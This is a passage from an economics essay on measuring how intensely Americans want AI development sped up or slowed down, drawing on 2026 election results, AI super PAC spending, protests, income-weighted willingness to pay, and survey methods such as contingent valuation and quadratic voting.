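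Politicians' behaviour suggests they feared the issue more than the results justified. Mamo noted that governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. One of them lost and the other won. If candidates in both parties move towards the voters, the issue can shape policy without deciding any race, so its effect won't show up in election results.

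### An experiment on switching votes

A randomised experiment can avoid the problem of a national swing. In the survey that Toscano and Stone ran for the Institute for Family Studies before the campaign, almost 6,200 Americans answered questions about a hypothetical candidate in their own district. The researchers randomly chose the candidate's party and one of three positions:

- making AI companies liable for harm to children
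- limiting the power of states to regulate AI
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres.

Each respondent saw one combination and said whether it would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The researchers subtracted the share who said "less likely" from the share who said "more likely". Because the combinations were assigned at random, a difference between the groups should reflect the position rather than the kind of person answering.

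Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state regulation badly hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, even among Trump voters, but it didn't hurt them elsewhere. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about faster permits, while Democrats opposed them. Toscano and Stone conclude that no pro-AI position they tested would win votes.

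The experiment measures what people say about their votes, which Toscano and Stone themselves advise taking "with a grain of salt". It also shows respondents a single position, so they don't have to weigh AI against prices, abortion or the war in Iran. Real voters often don't know where their candidate stands on AI. The experiment also asked directly about influence, and TrueDot's 24-point gap suggests that direct questions exaggerate it.

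The scoring is a more basic limit on measuring intensity, because a voter who would be slightly more likely to support a candidate offsets one who would never vote for that candidate again. The result is another count of people on each side, even though it is about how they would act. None of the three positions directly concerns the pace of AI. Someone can want companies held responsible for harming children and still want better AI next year. The position on permits comes closest, since data centres need power, and there the reaction was weakest among Republicans.

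### What the super PACs bought

Donors can show how strongly they feel by giving more, which voters can't do with a single vote. Much of the AI money went through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The total is higher because groups on both sides also spent money in state elections, as *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports.

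Two networks dominated campaign spending on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First's network, on condition that the money didn't go towards elections.

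Executives of one leading AI developer funded one network, and the chief executive of another helped fund the other, so the two networks don't represent industry against the public. Anthropic's support fits Amodei's calls for a slower pace, though it may also reflect business interest. OpenAI's Brockman might want faster development, or might just prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. Neither network campaigned for a particular pace.

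By Sledge's count, the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI, was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan-based House district. Sataua's figures for the race are a little higher, with about $15 million from Public First for Bores and $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him. Bores lost even though the side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much. But Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a win for faster AI development.

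The table adds some of the other races where the networks spent money.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | about $15 million for Bores | Lasher |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R), partly from an allied group | – | Andrews (D) |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
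| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Flint (R) | – | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Buckhout (R), in the primary | – | Davis (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $274,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Marques (R), in the primary | Figures (D) |

(The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The numbered seats are House districts.)

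Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Republicans lost six of the seven general elections in the table, whichever network had supported them. Public First nevertheless called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. Being the industry's candidate did look like a burden in South Carolina, where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline".

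The larger totals in headlines are even less informative. White's $250 million includes money from cryptocurrency companies, which spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, gave more than $400 million, five times what the AI super PACs spent. But he has many political interests, and in September he endorsed Amodei's call for slower development.

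### What a donation says about intensity

Economists can't infer a donor's willingness to pay for a policy from the size of a donation alone, because they don't know how much the donor expects the money to help. A donor who gives an amount *D* because it raises the chance of a preferred policy by *q* must value that policy at more than *D/q*. If a donor gives $25 million expecting to raise the chance by 10 percentage points, the policy must be worth at least $250 million to them. If they expect to raise it by only a tenth of a point, the policy must be worth at least $25 billion. The same donation could therefore come from someone with a mild preference who expects it to have a large effect, or someone with a strong preference who expects a small one. People also donate to gain access to politicians or to please friends, in which case the policy could be worth less to them than either figure.

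Super PAC spending of $79 million is about 29 cents per American adult, a tiny amount compared with the earlier example's estimate that a one-year delay would cost shareholders $3,300 per adult. But investors may care as much as the example suggests and still give little, because each can free-ride on the others' donations.

According to Stan, Leading the Future began with about $100 million, spent around $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The unspent money would be hard to explain if donors cared enormously and thought more advertising would work. A low *q* explains it easily, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. White suggests that groups may also choose safe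 seats because backing likely winners earns goodwill and makes their record look better.

Curi adds that the two networks' advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI. Perhaps their strategists thought voters cared more about other things, or that any praise of AI would backfire. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, instead attacked candidates of both parties over their positions on AI. It spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, who lost in North Carolina.

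Even a perfect measure of donors' willingness to pay would mostly reflect wealth. A $25 million gift is 1.25% of a $2 billion fortune, and $2,500 is the same share of $200,000. The two donors make a similar sacrifice, but the larger gift shifts mean willingness to pay 10,000 times as much. Three wealthy households gave $75 million to Leading the Future, and matching them would take 30,000 people giving $2,500 each.

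### Protesters and signatures

Time is more evenly distributed than money, since everyone has 24 hours a day. If each protester values a free Saturday at $200, 125,000 protesters give up as much as one $25 million donor. Protest turnout is therefore a better measure than donations of how many people care strongly, though students and retired people can spare a day more easily than parents with two jobs.

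The most visible protests of 2026 were against data centres. *July 2026 POLITICO Poll results on data centers, taxes and candidate scandals* (Wiederkehr, 2026) includes a photograph of a demonstrator in New Port Richey, Florida, during a nationwide protest against data centre expansion, and Newsweek ran a photograph of another protest, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in October. Neither gives turnout figures, and some protesters may have objected only to a local site.

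Campaigns to slow AI itself have relied heavily on signatures. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter on a six-month pause gathered more than 30,000, and its 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence gathered more than 100,000. Volunteer groups such as PauseAI, founded in 2023, also protest outside AI companies, but through 2025 their demonstrations usually drew dozens of people. Signing a statement takes a minute, so it mostly shows which side people favor rather than how strongly they feel. People who return to a small protest month after month show much more commitment, but there may be few of them.

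On the fast side, effective accelerationism began as a social media movement in 2022, and its supporters have been better known for posts and manifestos than for marches. Small-scale evidence from a petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues also suggests that the fast side is less active. Three times as many people signed the petition to protect workers from automation as signed the one to promote automation.

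People can strongly want fast AI development without campaigning for it, because it is already happening. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to advance AI, so a patient hoping for a cure or an enthusiast waiting for the next model has little to gain from protesting, while opponents have to act if they want anything to change. Opponents can also organise more easily when they live near each other, as neighbours of a proposed data centre do, whereas people with a rare illness are spread across the country. If Congress were about to pass a law that would really slow AI development, those who want speed would have a reason to organise, and their numbers would be easier to judge.

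## Does the answer depend on how intensity is measured?

Measuring intensity by dollars donated to campaigns can give the opposite answer to measuring it by hours spent protesting, even for the same people. With willingness to pay (WTP), whether the total favours faster or slower AI can also depend on how much weight a rich person's dollar gets, and on whether survey respondents state what they would pay or what they would accept as compensation.

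### When an investor's dollar counts for less

Suppose 1% of adults are investors who would each pay $100,000 for faster AI development, and 64% want it slower, the same share as in the AP-NORC poll. That 64% is made up of 20% of adults who would each pay $3,000 to slow it and 44% who would each pay $500. The other 35% would pay nothing either way. All of these numbers are assumptions.

| Group | Share of adults | WTP for more speed | Contribution to the mean |
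|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 1% | +$100,000 | +$1,000 |
| Strong opponents | 20% | −$3,000 | −$600 |
| Mild opponents | 44% | −$500 | −$220 |
| Everyone else | 35% | $0 | $0 |

The median willingness to pay for faster AI is −$500, but the mean is +$180, so the skew runs towards fast. The investors could fully compensate every opponent and still have $180 left for each adult in the country.

Now suppose the investors earn 50 times the median income and everyone else earns the median. Economists who think a dollar matters less to a rich person multiply each person's WTP by a weight,

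w = (y / y_m)^(−ε),

where y is the person's income, y_m is the median income, and ε says how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. With ε at 1.4, the investors' weight is 50^(−1.4), or about 0.0042. Each investor's $100,000 counts as about $418, and the mean falls to about −$816. The population now favours slower AI, and because −$816 is below the median, the skew runs towards slow as well. Nobody's preferences have changed.

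ε = 1 is the easiest case to interpret because the weight turns dollars into shares of income. Giving up $100,000 is then as hard for an investor as giving up $2,000 is for someone on the median income, so each investor cares less than a strong opponent who would pay $3,000. When ε is 1.4, each investor cares less than even a mild opponent.

| Weighting | An investor's $100,000 counts as | Mean WTP |
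|---|---|---|
| None (ε = 0) | $100,000 | +$180 |
| ε = 1 | $2,000 | −$800 |
| ε = 1.4 | $418 | −$816 |
| ε = 2 | $40 | −$820 |
| ε = 1.4, but no weight below 0.2 | $20,000 | −$620 |

The exact value of ε hardly matters here, because the mean is negative whenever ε is above about 0.05 and falls below the median once ε is above about 0.3.

### Should policy use these weights?

Economists estimate ε from choices such as saving or buying insurance, in which people give up money when they are richer to have more when they are poorer. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, cites a recent review that puts ε between 1.2 and 2.0. At an ε of 1.6, a dollar counts about 2.5 times as much for a household on $40,000 a year as for one on the median income, and half as much for a household on $138,000. Acland worked on the first weighted analysis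 to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and wants agencies to use the method more widely.

The figure of 1.4 comes from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which told federal agencies in 2023 that they could use such weights. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) notes that the office withdrew this guidance in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 version. British guidance also provides for weights.

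The argument for weighting is that unweighted WTP, like campaign donations, partly reflects how much people own. That is a good reason to correct for wealth when measuring which side feels more strongly.

Weights this small have odd consequences, though. If an investor's dollar is weighted at 0.4 cents, a policy that costs an investor $200 and gives someone on the median income $1 counts as an improvement. Critics reply that a government can move money from rich to poor with far less waste through taxes and benefits. Most of the official peer reviewers also thought the 2023 changes on this point were a mistake, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025).

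The evidence is also thinnest for the people who matter most in this example. Acland recommends that no weight go above 5 or below 0.2, limits that correspond to incomes of roughly $14,000 and $140,000 after taxes and benefits. Economists know little about what an extra dollar is worth to people outside that range. Acland calls the limits arbitrary, but they keep anyone's weight from falling to nearly zero. The lower limit makes the investors' money count for almost 50 times as much as it would without it, yet the mean in the example is still −$620.

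Weighting would not have this effect if the 1% were patients hoping for a cure. A patient on the median income has a weight of 1, so the mean would stay at +$180. If the patients earned half the median and could still find $100,000 each, their weight would be 2.6 and the mean would rise to about +$1,820. Income weights therefore favour the slow side only to the extent that rich people make up the intense part of the fast side. (Income is a poor guide to what retired people can afford, since many have a low income and a paid-off house.)

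The 2023 guidance exempted risks of death from the weights because agencies value every life equally. If we followed that rule for AI, we would give less weight to what shareholders would pay to protect their profits, but not to what anyone would pay to avoid a catastrophe or to live longer.

### Paying for safety and being paid to give it up

For small risks of death, willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA), the compensation a person would demand, are nearly the same. For large risks, WTA can be much higher than WTP, because wealth limits only WTP.

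A simple model shows how the gap arises. Suppose that being alive with wealth w gives a person satisfaction of 1 − a/w, and that being dead gives zero. Each extra dollar then adds less satisfaction than the last, and satisfaction never reaches 1. Assume also that the person has $200,000 and doesn't care about leaving money to heirs. Setting a at about $3,900 then gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, the figure used in the earlier estimates of what avoiding catastrophe is worth.

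The most this person would pay to remove a risk of death p is the x that solves

1 − a/(w − x) = (1 − p)(1 − a/w).

The left side is life without the risk but with less money, and the right side is life with the risk. The least they would accept to take on the same risk is the y that solves

(1 − p)(1 − a/(w + y)) = 1 − a/w.

| Risk of death | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to take it on |
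|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $995 | $1,005 |
| 0.1% | $9,500 | $10,500 |
| 1% | $67,000 | $204,000 |
| 1.5% | $86,000 | $638,000 |
| 2% | $100,000 | no amount is enough |
| 10% | $167,000 | no amount is enough |

Above a risk of death of about 1.96%, WTA becomes infinite. This person would rather have $200,000 and certain survival than limitless wealth and a 98% chance of survival. The same person would accept $1,005 for a one in 10,000 risk, so they are not being irrational or refusing on principle.

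Whether willingness to pay (WTP) or willingness to accept (WTA) applies depends on who holds which rights. If companies have a right to develop AI at the present pace, people who fear it have to pay for a slowdown, so their WTP counts. If people have a right not to face the danger, those who want fast development have to buy their consent, so the WTA of the people at risk counts. Likewise, for patients who hope for a cure, WTP applies if others are entitled to a slow pace, and WTA applies if the patients are entitled to a fast one.

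In a hypothetical case, two groups each make up 1% of the population. People in the first think the faster pace adds 1% to their risk of death. People in the second are ill and think it lowers theirs by 1%. Both groups behave as in the table, and nobody else cares about the pace.

| Who has the right | The fearful | The ill | Mean WTP for more speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want the faster pace | would pay $67,000 each | would need $204,000 each | about +$1,370 |
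| People who want the slower pace | would need $204,000 each | would pay $67,000 each | about −$1,370 |

Both sides have identical stakes, so whichever side holds the right always has the longer tail. If the risk is 2% or more, that tail would be infinitely long.

Today the law mostly lets companies build AI as fast as they can, and asking people what they would pay to slow it assumes that companies are entitled to do so. Many people would object that nobody may expose others to a risk of death without their consent, whereas no patient has a right to a cure by a particular date. On that view, the right measures are how much money people who fear AI would require to accept fast development (their WTA) and how much ill people would pay for it (their WTP), which pushes the skew towards slow. Someone on the fast side could answer that a legal slowdown would take away a treatment that a patient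 was going to get, and that deaths from delay matter as much as deaths from AI. Economists have no special way of settling this disagreement, but the answer can determine the sign of the mean.

Researchers who measure WTA have to put a ceiling on it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users in March 2026 whether they would give up AI tools for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. They used WTA because people already have the tools. The mean was $124.50, but the median was only about $11. The mean depends on the ceiling because twelve percent of users turned down $500. They account for about $60 of the $124.50, and if each of them would have required $5,000, the mean would be about $665.

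The result is good evidence that a minority of users values today's AI far more than the typical user does, but it isn't good evidence that this minority wants faster development.

### Asking people what they would pay

Nobody sells a slower or faster pace of AI, so researchers can't infer its value from purchases. Economists can use assumptions about risk to calculate what people ought to pay. For example, Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even small extinction risks from AI. To learn what people would actually give up, researchers have to ask them. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that the big advantage of asking is that the choices need not exist in the real world.

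One method is contingent valuation, in which people vote in an imaginary referendum on a policy that would raise their taxes by a stated amount, which varies from person to person. If 60% would vote for the policy at $200 a year and 40% would at $500, then 40% are willing to pay at least $500 and another 20% are willing to pay between $200 and $500. With enough amounts, researchers can estimate the whole distribution of willingness to pay, including the mean and the median.

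The other main method is the discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between packages that differ in several features, including cost. Researchers then estimate how much each feature adds to a package's appeal. If delaying AI by a year adds as much appeal as cutting the cost by $300, the delay is worth $300 to the average respondent. Varying several features at once makes it harder for people to guess what the researchers are looking for, but the average can hide a small group that would pay a hundred times as much.

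Cook, Jeuland and Ludwig (2025), in *Valuing the benefits of reducing firearm violence in the United States*, used contingent valuation for another shared danger. In the summer of 2022, they asked 660 American adults to vote on a package of state measures that would cut gun violence by either 20% or 40%. The package came with a randomly chosen tax of $75, $200, $500 or $1,200 a year. People who voted yes were then asked to vote again at double the tax, and the rest at half.

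| Cut in gun violence | Mean WTP per household | Median WTP per household |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $744 a year | $364 a year |
| 40% | $891 a year | $435 a year |

The mean is about twice the median. Cook and colleagues note that a referendum on a tax equal to the mean would therefore fail, even though the benefits would cover the cost. This case is simpler than AI because everyone wants the same thing and differs only in how much they want it. Cook and colleagues also assumed that the values follow a lognormal distribution, which has no negative values and a long tail of high ones. In a simpler version of their analysis, which ignored people's age, income and other characteristics, the mean and median were both $744. The gap between mean and median, which is what we want to know for AI, thus depends partly on the statistical model.

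The study also illustrates the best-known weakness of these surveys. A 40% cut is twice as good as a 20% cut, but people would pay only 20% more for it. Cook and colleagues expected people to pay less than double because budgets are limited, and they count it in the survey's favour that people would pay more at all. Still, a typical household willing to pay $364 could surely have afforded more than another $71. Many people seem to be showing that they care about the cause rather than putting a price on the particular reduction.

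With AI, this insensitivity could be severe. Someone might offer $500 to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point and $550 to cut it by ten. The first answer implies a value of $50,000 per expected life saved, and the second implies $5,500. Both are a tiny fraction of the value of a statistical life (VSL), and we can't infer from either what the person would pay for a delay of a particular length.

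A second problem is hypothetical bias, the tendency of people to offer more in a survey than they would actually pay. The petition experiment described earlier found something similar with effort, since far more people promised to sign than did. If both sides exaggerate by the same factor, the mean keeps its sign. In the investor example, though, a fairly small difference in exaggeration would change it. If the slow side answered truthfully and the investors would really pay $80,000 instead of the $100,000 they stated, the mean would drop from +$180 to −$20.

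Societies' sacrifices in real emergencies provide a rough check. According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. At today's incomes, that is about $3,400 per person. If that sacrifice had removed the whole risk, the implied value of a life would be about $1.1 million, and if it removed only a third, about $3.4 million. Both are well below $10 million, though above what Chevalier inferred from spending on asteroid defence. This isn't a clean measure either, because part of the loss came from illness and fear rather than a decision to buy safety.

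Some people refuse to trade at all. Some vote no at every price because they distrust the government or object to new taxes, and a careless analyst would record them as not caring about the danger. Cook and colleagues asked everyone who rejected both amounts whether they would support the measures for free, which identifies those who object to the measures themselves. On AI, some moral opponents would refuse any compensation, and some enthusiasts might think it outrageous to pay for progress. Analysts often drop such answers, but doing so here would be a serious mistake because it could remove the people with the strongest preferences on both sides.

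### Surveys with a limited budget of votes

Some researchers avoid dollars by giving every respondent the same number of credits to divide among several issues. They use quadratic voting, in which the number of credits required is the square of the number of votes cast on an issue, so respondents who express a very strong view on one issue have fewer credits left for the others.

Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, tested quadratic voting with about 3,200 registered voters in February 2016. The ten issues included gun checks, abortion and the minimum wage. One group answered on an ordinary seven-point scale, one voted using 100 credits, and one did both. In the group that did both, 13.1% of people gave an extreme answer on at least eight of the ten issues when using the scale, which set no limit on extreme answers. With credits, only 7.2% cast a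 strong vote (three or more votes) on that many issues. People also thought harder about their answers when using credits, going back to change about a third of them, compared with a twelfth on the scale.

The credits distinguished between people whom the ordinary scale had grouped together. Among those who gave the strongest support on the scale, 42% wanted to know how to take action. Among people who used credits, that interest was lower for those who bought three votes and higher for those who bought more. However, ticking a box to ask for information requires little sacrifice, and the company that designed both versions of the survey had developed its own software for the credit method.

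In a harder test, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024, *Who cares?*) randomly assigned 3,551 American adults to answer on an ordinary scale, to answer on an ordinary scale and then say how important the issue was to them personally, or to spend 100 credits across ten issues. Respondents then entered a lottery for $100 and could promise part of any winnings to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could also write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

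All three methods predicted who would act, but credits predicted it best. In the later tasks, the link between answers and behaviour was at least twice as strong with credits as with the ordinary scale. Adding a question about importance made the link at most half again as strong as with the ordinary scale alone, and that gain could have been chance. Credits also revealed self-interest that the scale missed. Nearly everyone strongly supports equal pay for women on an ordinary scale, but women spent more credits on it than men did.

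These results affect how to read polls about AI, in which people wary of it choose the strongest answer more often than people who welcome it. Some of the wary respondents may be repeating what people like them are supposed to think, and would spend their credits on other issues. Few voters name AI as their top issue, which suggests that many of the wary respondents would do so.

Like the 100 points in Casella and Sanchez's study, though, equal credits can't reveal a very long tail. Suppose the four groups in the first example took such a survey. Investors spend all their credits on AI and get ten votes each, strong opponents buy three, and mild opponents buy one. The mean is then −0.94 votes, on the slow side and just above the median of −1. If strong opponents bought four votes, the mean would be −1.14, below the median, so the skew would run towards slow. However much investors care, they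 are only 1% of respondents and can add at most 0.1 to the mean. That is less than a quarter of what mild opponents subtract with one vote each, so investors can't move the mean to the fast side.

Someone who thinks each person should have an equal say may regard this as an advantage over dollars. But a person with a hundred strong opinions looks less intense about AI than someone who cares only about AI. Cavaillé and colleagues also warn that three votes from one person need not mean the same as three votes from another. The method is harder to use, too, and 6% of people dropped out of the credit version, compared with 1% in the other versions. Using it to make decisions carries a further risk. In simulations based on the four California propositions described earlier, *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* found that quadratic voting more often let a minority win when the majority had more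 at stake in total.

None of the issues in these surveys concerned AI. The closest exercise seems to be in *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), in which 114 people tried quadratic and other kinds of voting on how AI models should behave, not on how quickly better ones should be developed.

### A survey that would answer the question

No published survey appears to have asked people what they would pay for AI to develop faster or slower. The closest experiment is in Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen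 than those that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was clear in every country except China, where it was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The proposals listed no cost, so the answers can't be converted into willingness to pay. They also don't show how strongly anyone feels, because a 12-point gap could come from a small group that always picks safety or a large one that leans slightly towards it. People with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others did. If richer people tend to favor faster development, adding up willingness to pay without adjusting for income will make the public look more supportive of speed than counting everyone equally would.

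A survey that could answer the question would begin by describing a specific change, such as an agreement among all countries to delay each new generation of AI by one year, or a public programme to bring each one forward by a year. Applying the change to every country would stop worries about China from distorting the answers, and a second group could see a version that applied only to the United States. Other groups would see six months or three years instead of one year, to check that people would pay more for a bigger change.

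Respondents would first say whether they wanted AI development to go faster or slower, since a model like the one for gun violence, which assumes that everybody wants the same thing, would not work here. They would then vote on that change at a randomly chosen tax. The tax would have to range from about $10 to $100,000, payable over ten years, because a maximum of $1,200 would hide the strongest preferences on both sides. A separate group would say how large a payment would make up for AI development moving in the direction they disliked. People who refused every amount would be reported as a separate category.

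Sample size is a bigger obstacle than wording. In the example with investors, individual WTP varies so much that the mean from a random sample of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about $630. Distinguishing a mean of +$180 from zero would take about 12,000 people, fewer than 130 of whom would be investors. It would be cheaper to interview several hundred people from each group likely to care a great deal, such as the seriously ill, large shareholders, AI researchers, people who expect catastrophe and workers who expect to lose their jobs, and then weight each group by its share of the population. Those shares would need to be known precisely, because if investors who would pay $100,000 made up 0.8% of adults instead of 1%, the mean would be negative.

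Questions about income and wealth would let researchers report the mean with and without weights. Questions about p(doom), and about whether slowing down would reduce the danger, would help explain people's answers. Some respondents should also face a choice with real consequences. Researchers could easily adapt Cavaillé and colleagues' lottery by letting winners give part of $1,000 to a group that campaigns for faster or slower AI. Other respondents could divide 100 credits among the pace of AI and nine familiar issues.

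The people who might decide the result, such as billionaires and dying patients, would be the hardest to survey. They seldom fill in questionnaires, and recruiting them through investor networks or patient charities would attract those with the strongest views. A survey could still narrow the range of possible results considerably by measuring how strongly the other 99% feel, which would show how strongly the remaining 1% would have to feel to outweigh them.
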